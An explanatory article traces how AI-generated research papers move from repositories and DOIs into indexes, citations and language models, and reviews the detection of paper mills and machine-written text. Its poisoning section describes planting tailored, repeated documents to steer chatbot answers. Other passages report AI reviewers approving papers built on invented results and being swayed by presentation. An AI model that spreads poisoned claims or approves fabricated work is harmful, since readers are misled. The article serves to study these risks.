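# AI-generated papers in permanent archives and their effect on later AI systems

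## How papers reach the scholarly record and AI systems

AI-generated papers are research papers, reviews and datasets whose content comes mainly from a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People upload them with little or no review to repositories, which are websites that store research outputs and usually give each one a permanent identifier. A paper in a repository is part of the scholarly record, the body of research outputs that scientists cite and libraries preserve. It can then spread to academic search engines, the reference lists of other papers, and AI systems that answer people's questions.

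Some of these papers may be sound, but others contain claims nobody has tested. Each stage on the way into the scholarly record and AI systems can make those claims look a little more established.

Suppose a man with no connection to sleep research asks a chatbot to write a paper about an experiment that never took place. The paper reports that twenty minutes of green light before bed improved adults' recall of word lists by 18 percent.

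### Writing

A few minutes later he has an abstract, a methods section, a table of results and a list of references. No one else is involved yet, so the only checks are the ones he chooses to make.

Before language models, writing a convincing fake paper took expertise and time. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this effort served as a rough filter, which kept many unreliable papers from being written and which journals and repositories came to rely on. AI has made papers easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. The work of checking is also repeated, because every reader who wants to verify an argument has to reconstruct it. Ma's is a position paper about incentives, so it gives a reason to expect more unreliable papers but doesn't estimate how many there are.

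### Deposit in a repository

The man now opens an account on Zenodo, a general-purpose repository run by the European physics laboratory CERN. He types in a title, author name and description, attaches the file and publishes it.

Zenodo has rules against what he is doing. *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* excludes material that comes largely from generative AI and has no verifiable connection to human research. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* gives AI-generated "findings" that present speculation as empirical results as an example of unsuitable content, and makes the depositor and the listed authors responsible for everything in the file. Zenodo also uses machine-learning models to detect spam, according to its *AI Usage Notice v1.0*. But it leaves peer reviewers and expert communities to assess whether a submission is scientifically correct. So the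 rule against invented results can be enforced only when somebody notices the invention, and the green-light paper's file does not state that there was no experiment.

He could instead have chosen a server for preprints, which are research manuscripts that authors make public before peer review. A manuscript usually appears online after a day or so, according to ASAPbio's *What is a preprint?* Many servers screen manuscripts first. In *Screening Procedures on bioRxiv*, the biology server bioRxiv (2022) described two rounds. First, in-house staff check that the submission is complete, within scope and a research article with data, and software compares its text with material already online to catch plagiarism. Then volunteer scientists mainly consider whether it is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. About 5 percent of submissions did not meet the criteria.

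The green-light paper might well pass screening. It has the form of a research article and contains what look like data, using a lamp at bedtime is harmless, and newly generated text may not match anything online. A screener could still become suspicious, but neither of the two main screening questions is whether the results are real. The human check is even quicker on arXiv, the large preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, presents ten papers in about ten minutes as a typical day's work and stresses that moderators are not referees.

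All these routes leave out peer review. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's editorial staff. The medical preprint server medRxiv tells readers that these referees may identify weaknesses in a paper's assumptions, methods and conclusions, and that a journal will typically publish only once its editors are satisfied that the authors have dealt with them. It warns that its own preprints have had no such endorsement and might contain errors.

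Peer review therefore gives somebody with relevant knowledge a chance to object to an article. This is useful, but it is a weaker check than many readers assume. Referees ordinarily read a manuscript without repeating the experiment, and they can miss invented data. ICMJE calls the value of peer review widely debated and warns of pseudo-journals that claim to review papers but do not. Many preprints are correct, but their readers have no sign that an expert outside the author's own circle has examined them.

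### Registration of a DOI

When the man publishes his paper, Zenodo also registers a DOI, or digital object identifier, for it. The DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* describes a DOI as a persistent identifier for an object of any kind, with a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, as in 10.1000/182. Entering it in a web browser takes a reader to the object or to a page about it. If the object moves, its keeper updates the address on file and the DOI stays the same. This is useful because ordinary web links break, and a citation should still work decades later.

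The two registration agencies that matter most for research are Crossref and DataCite. Crossref's *DataCite* (2019) distinguishes them by how the organisations that use them work. Crossref suits publishers, which have editorial processes for selecting papers and issuing corrections, while DataCite suits repositories, where researchers deposit datasets and other outputs themselves. But the Center for Open Science, which runs a platform for sharing research, chose to register its preprints with Crossref and its research projects with DataCite, so a reader cannot tell from the agency alone whether anyone has reviewed a paper.

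The agencies receive metadata, a structured description of the paper that covers who wrote it, when, where it appeared and sometimes which works it cites. DataCite's six required fields are the identifier, creator, title, publication year, publisher and resource type, and none of them concerns methods or evidence. Crossref leaves accuracy to the publishers that supply the records and, according to its *About the Metadata quality improvements category*, does not edit or correct the records itself. In its draft of new member practices, put out for consultation in 2026, Crossref repeats that it does not assess the quality of published research. It expects members to ensure that their authors are real people, and it can suspend or expel members for deceptive conduct, but these sanctions apply to organisations and come after registration.

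The man's DOI is thus genuine, but it doesn't make his paper any better. Readers may think it does. As early as 2016, Crossref complained on its blog that people mistook registration for a seal of approval, and called the DOI "a tool, not a badge of honor." This confusion is harmful when invented papers carry real DOIs. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) identified 1,655 such records on Zenodo that list nonexistent journals.

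Someone who uploads a paper to Zenodo can delete the record themselves within 30 days, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025). After that, they must send Zenodo's staff a justification for review. Either way, a "tombstone" page remains at the address so that existing citations do not break. Zenodo cannot remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

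### Entry in a scholarly index

Until the paper appears in a scholarly index, a searchable database of papers and citations, only someone with the link would find it. Nobody has to submit it to the index. Crossref and DataCite let anyone query their metadata through open software interfaces, according to Crossref's *Why metadata matters for research integrity* (2026). OpenAlex, a free index, continuously pulls records from both agencies and from repositories, according to its *How it's built*. It held more than 464 million works after an expansion in November 2025, according to Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University. About 192 million of those have poorer metadata, and users can choose whether to include them.

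Google Scholar uses automated programs called crawlers to fetch papers directly from websites. A site qualifies only if visitors can see the full text or the complete abstract without logging in or clicking through notices. The green-light paper meets that condition.

At this step, software mostly checks form, such as whether the file is readable and the record has a title and an author. It may also try to merge duplicates. A broad index is useful because a narrow one would leave out datasets, theses and work from scholars whose journals the big commercial databases ignore. But a preprint nobody has examined can then appear in search results alongside an article that went through two rounds of review, and readers have to look closely to tell them apart.

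### Citation by others

Suppose a graduate student searching for work on light and memory finds the paper and cites it in one line of an introduction. Indexes record that reference as a link from the student's paper to the cited one. Together, these links form the citation graph, a network of papers connected by their references. Crossref's Cited-by service uses this network to show how many times other works have cited a paper and to link to those works.

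The arrow records only that a reference exists, so a simple count treats it the same whether the student read the whole paper, agreed with it or meant to criticise it. A careful referee of the student's article might look up the source and object. If not, the man's paper gains a citation, and Google Scholar calls the number of citations an important part of how it ranks results. A higher rank could bring more readers and so more citations. How often this happens to worthless papers is an empirical question, but it can happen without bad faith from anyone after the original author.

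If three more articles repeat the 18 percent figure from the student's introduction, five papers will contain it, even though nobody has run the experiment.

### Use by an AI system

The paper can reach a language model in two ways, and they differ in speed and in how easily anyone can undo them.

One route into AI systems is training. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers assemble an enormous collection of text, called a training corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable.

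Take the sentence "Green light improved recall by 18 percent," and suppose the half-trained model gives "18" a probability of 0.01 after the word "by." The software computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.02, the penalty drops to about 3.9. Over the whole corpus the software tries to make the sum of these penalties small:

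$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the expression after the bar stands for the tokens before it. The formula does not depend on whether the sentence is true. Developers filter the corpus beforehand and train the model further afterwards, partly to make its answers more accurate, so a false sentence in the corpus need not lead to a false answer. A single paper among billions of documents may have no noticeable effect on the model, but a claim that many documents repeat is more likely to have one.

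The other way is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a language model answers from documents found by a search. The operator chooses a collection to search, which might be a company's files, a scholarly index or the open web. When a user asks whether green light helps memory, for example, search software looks for the most relevant passages. In one common design, it converts the question and each passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and picks the passages whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. The system then gives the model the question and those passages, and the model writes an answer, often with links to its sources, without any change to its parameters. Because the search measures closeness of topic, a fabricated study on the exact subject can outrank a sound study on a related one unless the operator has added a quality check.

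A document in a search collection can affect an answer on the day it arrives, and its direct effect stops once the operator removes it, provided no copy remains in the collection. (The student's article, with the same number in it, would still be there.) A document in a training corpus affects only models that developers train later. They cannot simply delete it from those models, because its influence lies in tiny changes spread across parameters that millions of other documents also shaped. Retraining without the document is sure to remove its influence but takes a lot of computing. "Unlearning" methods take less, but it is hard to confirm that they remove everything.

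### Contamination and poisoning

Contamination here means the presence of unreliable documents in the material an AI system uses. Retrieval contamination occurs in the collection the system searches, and training contamination occurs in the text from which a model learns. Neither term implies intent to harm. Ma uses the broader phrase "epistemic pollution" for legitimate-looking but unreliable work anywhere in the scientific system, including citation graphs and repositories. The phrase covers careless papers as well as fraudulent ones.

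Poisoning is contamination that someone introduces on purpose to change a system's output. If the man uploaded his study to lengthen his list of publications, and a chatbot later repeated its result, that would be contamination but not poisoning. The same file would be poisoning if he sold green lamps and uploaded it so that chatbots would recommend them.

Someone trying to mislead an AI system can word a document to match the questions people are likely to ask, and can upload twenty versions of it. Someone padding a CV has no reason to do this. Experiments in which researchers plant tailored documents can therefore show that a system is vulnerable, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary bad papers mislead that system.

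## What counts as AI-generated scholarship

A paper counts as AI-generated scholarship when its content (the ideas, method, results and argument) comes mainly from a language model. This includes a paper that a model produced and a person retyped by hand, but not a physicist's own paper if she only asked a chatbot to tidy her English.

People who complain about AI papers often treat three separate questions as one: who produced the text, whether anyone did the research, and whether the claims are true.

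### Three separate questions

Even without language models, a real experiment can give a wrong result and a paper can report invented data. In 2011 the physics collaboration OPERA measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The result was wrong because a badly connected fibre-optic cable had thrown off the timing. In the same year it emerged that the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel had invented the data behind dozens of papers.

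AI-generated papers vary just as much. Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 how many operations a Fourier transform needs, and that software has checked the proof. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two papers written by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents ran real experiments, but the papers' conclusions did not follow from the results. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers by having a model write papers around results it had made up.

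| | Content mainly from people | Content mainly from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Research done, claims correct | The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 | OpenAI's proof about the Fourier transform |
| Research done, claims wrong or unsupported | OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos | The two papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* |
| No research done | Stapel's invented data | The test papers of Jiang and colleagues |

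The bottom row covers both true and false claims because an invented result can be right by luck. If a sleep laboratory ran the green-light experiment and found an 18 percent improvement, the man's paper would be correct, but it still would have given nobody a reason to believe the claim.

### Hard cases

A study that people designed and carried out is human scholarship even if a model polished the text, but software that looks for machine-written text may still flag it. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied two detection methods to arXiv papers after the server stopped taking unpublished review articles in computer science. Machine-written text had increased substantially in all kinds of papers. It was more common in reviews, but reviews are a small part of arXiv, so the estimated number of machine-written papers was almost six times higher among the rest. These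 results are useful for assessing a policy aimed at reviews, but they are weaker evidence about AI-generated scholarship because the detectors analyze wording, which doesn't show whether an experiment took place.

Formulaic papers, such as those that repeat the same analysis on one column after another of a public health survey, are also hard to classify. They count as human work if a person chose and ran the analyses, because that is research of a sort, even if it adds little.

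When an autonomous research system writes a paper, the authorship is clear but the quality needs examining. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports reviews of two agent-written papers by researchers who wrote the human papers in its case studies. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent paper got a 2 and the other a 1. David Africa, one of the reviewers, found the experimental choices "bizarre" and apparently made after the fact. Viet Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signals existed. Both found the prose very hard to follow. The experiments did happen, so the papers are not fabricated, but a reader who trusted their conclusions would still be misled.

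OpenAI's mathematics is the best evidence that machine authorship is not itself a defect. Its proof about the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, establishes that in the standard linear-circuit model the transform takes about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations for $n$ data points, and no fewer. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, in which every definition, statement and step must be spelled out in code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, and it runs the same check whoever wrote the proof.

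Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. That is far less work than refereeing the whole argument. Lean also doesn't check other parts of scholarship, such as whether a paper credits earlier work. In October OpenAI released another computer-checked proof, showing that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it relies on.

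Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, passed on a warning that the next mathematics paper mills (businesses that sell papers and authorship) will produce correct proofs instead of fraudulent ones. Readers would have more to sift through, but the proofs would not mislead them.

Finally, some papers are openly labeled as AI-generated. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) invited papers with AI as the primary author and also used AI reviewers. Anyone who reads such a paper at its source can tell who wrote it. The label doesn't show whether the results are correct, and it may be lost when a search system extracts a single passage.

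### Archives that welcome AI-written papers

Several archives now exist for this kind of work, and they check very different things. aiXiv takes research proposals and papers from people or AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a design in *aiXiv* in which five language models review each submission and three votes are enough to publish it. By December 2025, the site was presenting itself as a free archive for "Human, Robot and AI Scientists", according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *aiXiv* (2025).

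AiraXiv also uses AI to review papers, but the reviews serve as advice to authors and readers. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026, *AiraXiv*) want papers to improve through repeated feedback instead of facing a single decision to accept or reject. The platform encourages negative results and AI-generated surveys, which other venues often reject.

GenRxiv requires authors to be human, to identify themselves with an ORCID iD (a registered identifier for researchers), and to promise that they have checked the work for accuracy. It does not require them to disclose what the AI did. AutoXiv requires a link to a fixed version of public code so that readers can try to rerun the work.

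Two projects have nearly the same name. One, clawXiv.org, is a preprint server that AI agents use through a programming interface. The guide that martinreviewer3 reproduced in *clawxiv-api* includes a warning to agents that their access key is their identity. The other project is a system for packaging and signing papers. Kornai (2026) proposed it in *ClawXiv*, crediting three language models as co-authors. It checks whether the files are complete, the paper compiles, the signatures match and the content meets a narrow safety standard. Kornai explicitly leaves scientific quality to authors and readers.

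ai.viXra opened in March 2025 as an offshoot of viXra, an archive with minimal gatekeeping. And *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a shared server on which automated laboratories upload reports and retrieve each other's. The agents did better when they could build on earlier reports. The same arrangement would let one agent's mistake become another's starting point.

Most of these archives look small or new. AutoXiv is early-stage by its own description, and GenRxiv illustrates its format with a sample record by Aristotle. The first conference to use AiraXiv handled 114 submissions. The older viXra has about 39,000 records, according to *ViXra* in SPI-Hub, a directory at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. But arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026 alone (Avasthi, 2026), so dedicated servers probably hold a small part of all AI-generated papers.

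How AI-generated papers enter scholarly indexes depends partly on their identifiers. aiXiv is designed to give every accepted submission a DOI, which indexes such as OpenAlex could use to find it. GenRxiv's sample record has an ARK, a different kind of persistent identifier, so those indexes would not find it that way, though a crawler like Google Scholar's could still find the page. SPI-Hub lists viXra's preprints as not searchable in PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical research.

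### AI reviewers as a quality screen

An archive for machine-written papers could easily receive more papers than human referees can read, so its quality control tends to depend on AI reviewers. Zhang and colleagues tested their panel of AI reviewers on ten papers by AI Scientist, an automated research system. The panel accepted one of the original papers, and seven after a model had revised them in response to AI feedback.

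The individual models' votes make this result look less solid. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten papers both times, while DeepSeek V3 accepted nine and then all ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only two of the revised versions. At least five of the seven successful papers must therefore have passed with only the votes of DeepSeek and two OpenAI models, and a different panel could have rejected most of them. The bar was also low, just below the usual standard for a workshop.

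AI judges, not human experts, assessed whether the revised science was better. They preferred the new version at least 90 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time when the authors included a letter answering the reviewers. A persuasive letter may have helped regardless of the paper. In a separate test against human decisions, the best model picked the accepted paper over the rejected one in about 82 percent of pairs from a 2024 machine-learning conference, after the researchers had removed borderline cases. Zhang and colleagues concede that simple majority voting may lack objectivity.

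AiraXiv reports results from a conference where three AI reviewers scored each submission and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 31.7 percent of the 82 AI-generated papers and 50.0 percent of the 32 human ones. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.43 with these decisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the accepted paper would have the higher AI score about 78 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to help an editor decide what to read first, but any cut-off would misclassify many papers.

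The papers in these tests were not meant to deceive anyone, but Jiang and colleagues studied papers that were. They had GPT-5 write papers on AI topics without running any experiments, and had three other OpenAI models review them. To choose a realistic pass mark, they first had the reviewing models score 200 real conference submissions with known outcomes. At a mark where real papers had at least a 50 percent chance of being accepted by humans, between 49 and 82 percent of the invented papers passed, depending on how GPT-5 presented them. At a stricter mark, 32 to 67 percent passed.

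The AI reviewers often flagged problems in a paper and approved it anyway. When the researchers told them to look for fabrication, they raised more concerns but also accepted more papers, 58 percent instead of 37 percent under the more lenient acceptance threshold. Their accuracy at detecting fabrication was between 45 and 67 percent, on a set where guessing would score 50 percent.

Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may well be better critics. But a reviewer who sees only the manuscript still cannot compare it with the actual results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) identified this problem and recommends giving AI reviewers the code and data too. Presentation can also sway AI reviewers. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that changes in presentation raised scores even though the science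 stayed the same.

AI review works better when the claim can be tested. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, published results from using AI to search for counterexamples to claims in arXiv mathematics papers. Major errors, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, appeared in 5.95 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026 and 1.46 percent of 137 papers from August and September. Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the drop.

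The later figure is only two papers, while the earlier rate would have produced about eight. But the share with no counterexample at all rose from 36 to 61 percent, a change that involves many more papers. Neither period's figures would include errors that the models cannot find.

bioRxiv's *q.e.d Science* (2025) also describes authors using AI to critique a paper before anyone else reads it. Authors can send a manuscript to an AI service that looks for gaps between claims and data. The service advises them but doesn't decide what bioRxiv posts.

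### Judging the work or its origin

Some researchers think archives should judge papers by their quality, regardless of who or what wrote them. Avasthi objects to arXiv's new limit of two submissions a month, which in her view ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. She argues that research remains human science whatever assists it, because people choose the questions and judge the results. That argument is strong for a scientist whose software analyses data overnight, but it applies less well to a system that chooses its own question and judges its own results.

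Other archives want human research behind every submission. Zenodo's rules suggest this position, as does *ai slop* (2025) from the engineering preprint server engrXiv. The server reports that its submissions rose from about 60 a month to nearly 200, and its moderators struggle to distinguish human-authored work from the rest. If an archive requires human research, its moderators don't have to assess every claim, and a person is responsible for mistakes.

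Monperrus's *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers* proposes a compromise in which AI papers go on a separate, fully transparent server, algorithms filter them for human readers, and their content is verified automatically.

The disagreement depends largely on how easily someone can check the work. A moderator can judge a Lean proof on quality alone, and a ban on machine authors would exclude correct mathematics. Judging the green-light study this way is impractical because a moderator would need evidence from outside the paper that forty people slept under a lamp. Human authorship is a poor substitute for that evidence, since human researchers such as Stapel have fabricated data. Asking for the code, raw data or proof file would be fairer to both human and AI authors, although data can also be faked.

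### Which question matters for contamination

Whether a paper is true matters most. Sorting papers by whether a human or an AI wrote them would misjudge both OpenAI's Fourier proof, which is a sound source for a chatbot, and a paper by Stapel, which isn't. But nobody can establish the truth of most papers on the day they appear, so in practice it is more useful to ask whether someone did the research and whether it supports the conclusion.

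Authorship still matters indirectly, because a model can write unsupported papers much faster than people can check them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now the bottleneck. They found much less evidence about whether the resulting papers shape later AI systems.

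Training is a partial exception, because there it matters whether a machine wrote the text, even if the text is accurate. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the new models can produce less varied text, even if every sentence they learned from was true.

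## Detecting paper mills and machine-written papers

A finished paper rarely shows whether anyone did the research. People who look for fake or mass-produced papers therefore rely on traces of how they were made, such as strange wording, a photograph that also appears in another paper, or a title that follows the same template as hundreds of others. Some methods flag individual papers, while others only estimate how many such papers a large collection contains.

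### Tortured phrases

Before chatbots, a paper mill could copy a published article and run it through paraphrasing software to get it past plagiarism checkers. The software replaced words with synonyms, even inside technical terms, so "artificial neural network" became "fake neural organization" and "signal to noise" became "flag to commotion." *Tortured phrases* (2021) gave these expressions their name and reported them mainly in computer science.

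Tortured phrases make good search terms because almost nobody writes them on purpose. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) describes a website that searches the literature for known tortured phrases and lists the papers that contain them. Scientists read the listed papers, and some post their objections on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research. Readers often notice new phrases, which the team adds to later searches. In 2022 a list of 276 phrases had led to 1,694 papers. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the screener had found more than 18,000 articles with at least five different phrases, and that journals had retracted only about 2,900 of them.

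Some false alarms are easy to correct. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about the problem, quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expected the screener to flag it and a human checker to clear it. Papers by writers with limited English are harder to judge. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) accepts that a small portion of the phrases may be these writers' honest mistakes, while *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* rejects that explanation. The rejection is plausible for technical terms, because researchers learn terms like "neural network" from the papers in their field, even if their grammar is weak. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), an account by the screener's developer, treats the phrases as tips about where to look.

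The bigger weakness is that the search finds only phrases already on the list, and language models rarely garble technical terms. It would miss the green-light paper, which would contain no tortured phrases.

### Reused images and suspicious networks

Images can give stronger evidence, because one photograph cannot record two different experiments. In 2018 Jana Christopher, who worked for the publisher FEBS Press, reported groups of manuscripts whose Western blots (pictures whose dark bands show proteins in a sample) had identical backgrounds. The authors had no obvious connection. According to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, someone had probably pasted the same bands onto the same empty background to illustrate unrelated results.

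In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a network of 2,213 articles, with 4,188 links between pairs that PubPeer commenters had reported for sharing an image. Articles in the same tightly linked cluster mostly came out at around the same time and with the same few publishers, as one would expect if mills made papers in batches from a bank of images and had help at certain journals. An honest author attaching the wrong file once would not produce such clusters. Journals had retracted 34.1 percent of the articles. Only about 2 percent of the articles in the network appeared in 2022 or later, so nearly all of this fraud happened without ChatGPT.

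Richardson and colleagues also looked for editors who let such papers through. PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each article, so they could calculate how many retractions each editor would have by chance, given the journal's retraction rate in each year. They flagged 45 editors because of retractions, critical PubPeer comments or unusually close ties to other flagged editors. These editors had handled 1.3 percent of the journal's articles but 30.2 percent of its retracted ones. More than half of them had also written articles that the journal retracted.

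A result like this justifies investigating the editors, but it doesn't prove that any one of them was corrupt. An editor in a field that mills target would see more fake papers than an editor in another field. Richardson and colleagues could check for this effect only in cell biology, where the pattern held.

They combined experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products into a collection of 32,786 articles. Their most quoted result is that the yearly number of these articles doubled every 1.5 years, which is growth of about 59 percent a year. The number of retracted articles doubled every 3.3 years, and the number of all publications doubled every 15 years, or grew about 5 percent a year.

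These rates count only detected papers, so they would rise if more people looked. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may always have been widespread and only now be coming to light. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, a commentary by one of them, adds that the collection is biased across fields and years and that "paper mill" has no standard definition. The New York Times (2025) reported the team's estimate that there may be 100 times as many mill papers as they identified. That would be more than three million papers, but the estimate comes from a statistical model and nobody has found them.

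Inspecting papers in one field closely avoids some of this guesswork. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* covers 608 studies of early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and classifies 243 of them (40.0 percent) as problematic. Research on this topic had grown suddenly, which may have attracted paper mills, so the rate across medicine could be much lower.

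### Output above the trend

Mills and hurried researchers can download data instead of inventing it. Large public health datasets contain thousands of variables, and software can test one after another for an association with a disease. If someone tests 1,000 variables that have no effect, about 50 will pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and each could become a paper.

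Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for signs of this in 36 health data sources. The group, based mainly at the University of Surrey, counted the articles in OpenAlex that mentioned each source in the title or abstract. To estimate how many papers would have appeared anyway, they fitted a forecasting model called ARIMA to the years from 2014 to 2022. In the version they used, the change from one year to the next depends on the previous change and on how far the model missed it:

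$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}) + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of papers in year $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of that year's change that the model did not predict. Software chooses the values of $\phi$ and $\theta$ that best fit the earlier years, then runs the equation forward to 2025 with future errors set to zero. The excess is the actual count minus the forecast.

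Nine sources had more papers in 2025 than the upper end of the forecast's 95 percent interval. Among them were NHANES, an American health and nutrition survey, and FAERS, a database of suspected drug side effects. The totals for these nine work out as follows:

| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 7,655 |
| Forecast for 2025 | 11,428 |
| Published in 2025 | 23,005 |
| Excess in 2025 | 11,577 |

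Output tripled from 7,655 papers in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The forecast already included 3,773 of the 15,350 additional papers, so only the other 11,577 count as excess. They make up about half of the 2025 total.

Titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a collection of American public health databases, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. For comparison, Spick and colleagues ran the same analysis on genomics papers, a field that has tightened its standards against false discoveries. The number of genomics papers grew 1.4-fold, and the share of titles containing any given word changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

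The excess of 11,577 papers is good evidence that something changed in how people produce these papers. It can't identify individual fakes, because it is a difference between two totals. A mill may have written some of the papers within the forecast total, and a careful team may have written some of the extra ones after a data source released new material, as UK Biobank did several times. The forecast is also based on nine years of data, and publication counts after 2022 might have departed from it for other reasons.

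The excess also doesn't measure AI use. Spick and colleagues say they cannot distinguish organized mills from individuals working separately with language models. Many of the papers probably report real analyses of real data, so they would be formulaic but not fabricated. The Problematic Paper Screener would miss most of them because they seldom contain tortured phrases.

### Excess words

Language models use certain words, such as "delves," unusually often. If those words suddenly become more common across a large body of papers, models have probably helped write or edit some of them. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used this method to estimate that models had processed at least 10 percent of the abstracts added to PubMed in 2024.

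In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) improved the method and applied it to about 1.2 million open-access papers. Their simplest example is the word "these," which appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025. From its use between 2018 and 2022, they projected that it would have appeared in 33 percent if language models did not exist.

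The gap of 17 percentage points understates model use, because some model-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let $q$ be the observed share of abstracts with the word, $p$ the projected human share, $m$ the share among model-assisted abstracts, and $\beta$ the proportion of abstracts that had a model's help. Then

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{q-p}{m-p} \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

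Nobody knows $m$, but it can't be more than 1, which gives the bound on the right. For "these" the bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent.

A longer list of words improves the bound up to a point. Nearly every model-assisted paper will contain at least one word on the list, which brings $m$ close to 1 and the bound close to the true value. If the list is too long, nearly every human paper also contains one of the words, and the estimate becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues chose lists of intermediate length, and in simulations their estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true value.

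An estimated 89 percent of the papers from December 2025 show signs of a model's help somewhere in the text, and 68 percent show them in the abstract. When passages of equal length are compared, the signs appear in 68 percent of discussion sections but only 32 percent of methods sections, which suggests that many authors use models more for argument and presentation than for describing what they did.

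The estimate depends on how often people would use the listed words without a language model. In one calculation, 95 percent of 2025 papers contained at least one word from a fixed list. The resulting estimate of 68 percent implies that about 84 percent of human-written papers were projected to contain one. If people had picked up the words from chatbots and the true figure were 89 percent, the estimate would fall to about 55 percent. Some authors now avoid these words, which would make the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small and note that over 70 percent of respondents to a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley reported using language models for writing assistance.

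An alternative is to have models generate sample text, measure its word frequencies, and find the mix of human and model text that best matches the literature. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1.12 million papers up to September 2024. The estimate depends on which models and instructions produce the samples. Two groups that used this method on computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the share of model text at 18 and 35 percent.

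None of these figures can be applied to a single paper. With the 68 percent estimate for abstracts in December 2025, the formula above gives an abstract containing the word "these" about a 79 percent chance of having had a model's help, and an abstract without it a 57 percent chance. Such a small difference is enough for a precise estimate across hundreds of thousands of abstracts, but an editor can learn almost nothing from it about one manuscript.

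### Classifiers for single papers

Classifiers are programs that estimate whether an individual text is AI-written. Their developers typically collect passages that people wrote before ChatGPT, have language models write counterparts, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. The network gives each new passage a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which a passage counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more AI-written passages through.

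*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested detection on mathematics by removing passages from arXiv papers of 2019 to 2021 and having 15 models fill the gaps. Its classifier, which examines an image of the page, caught 92 percent of the proofs and 93 percent of the prose written by the most advanced models when set to flag only 0.1 percent of human passages. Pangram 4, a leading commercial classifier, caught 32 percent of the proofs when working from text extracted from a PDF, and 66 percent when its threshold was lowered. Estimates of AI use in mathematics that rely on Pangram's own labels are therefore likely to be too low.

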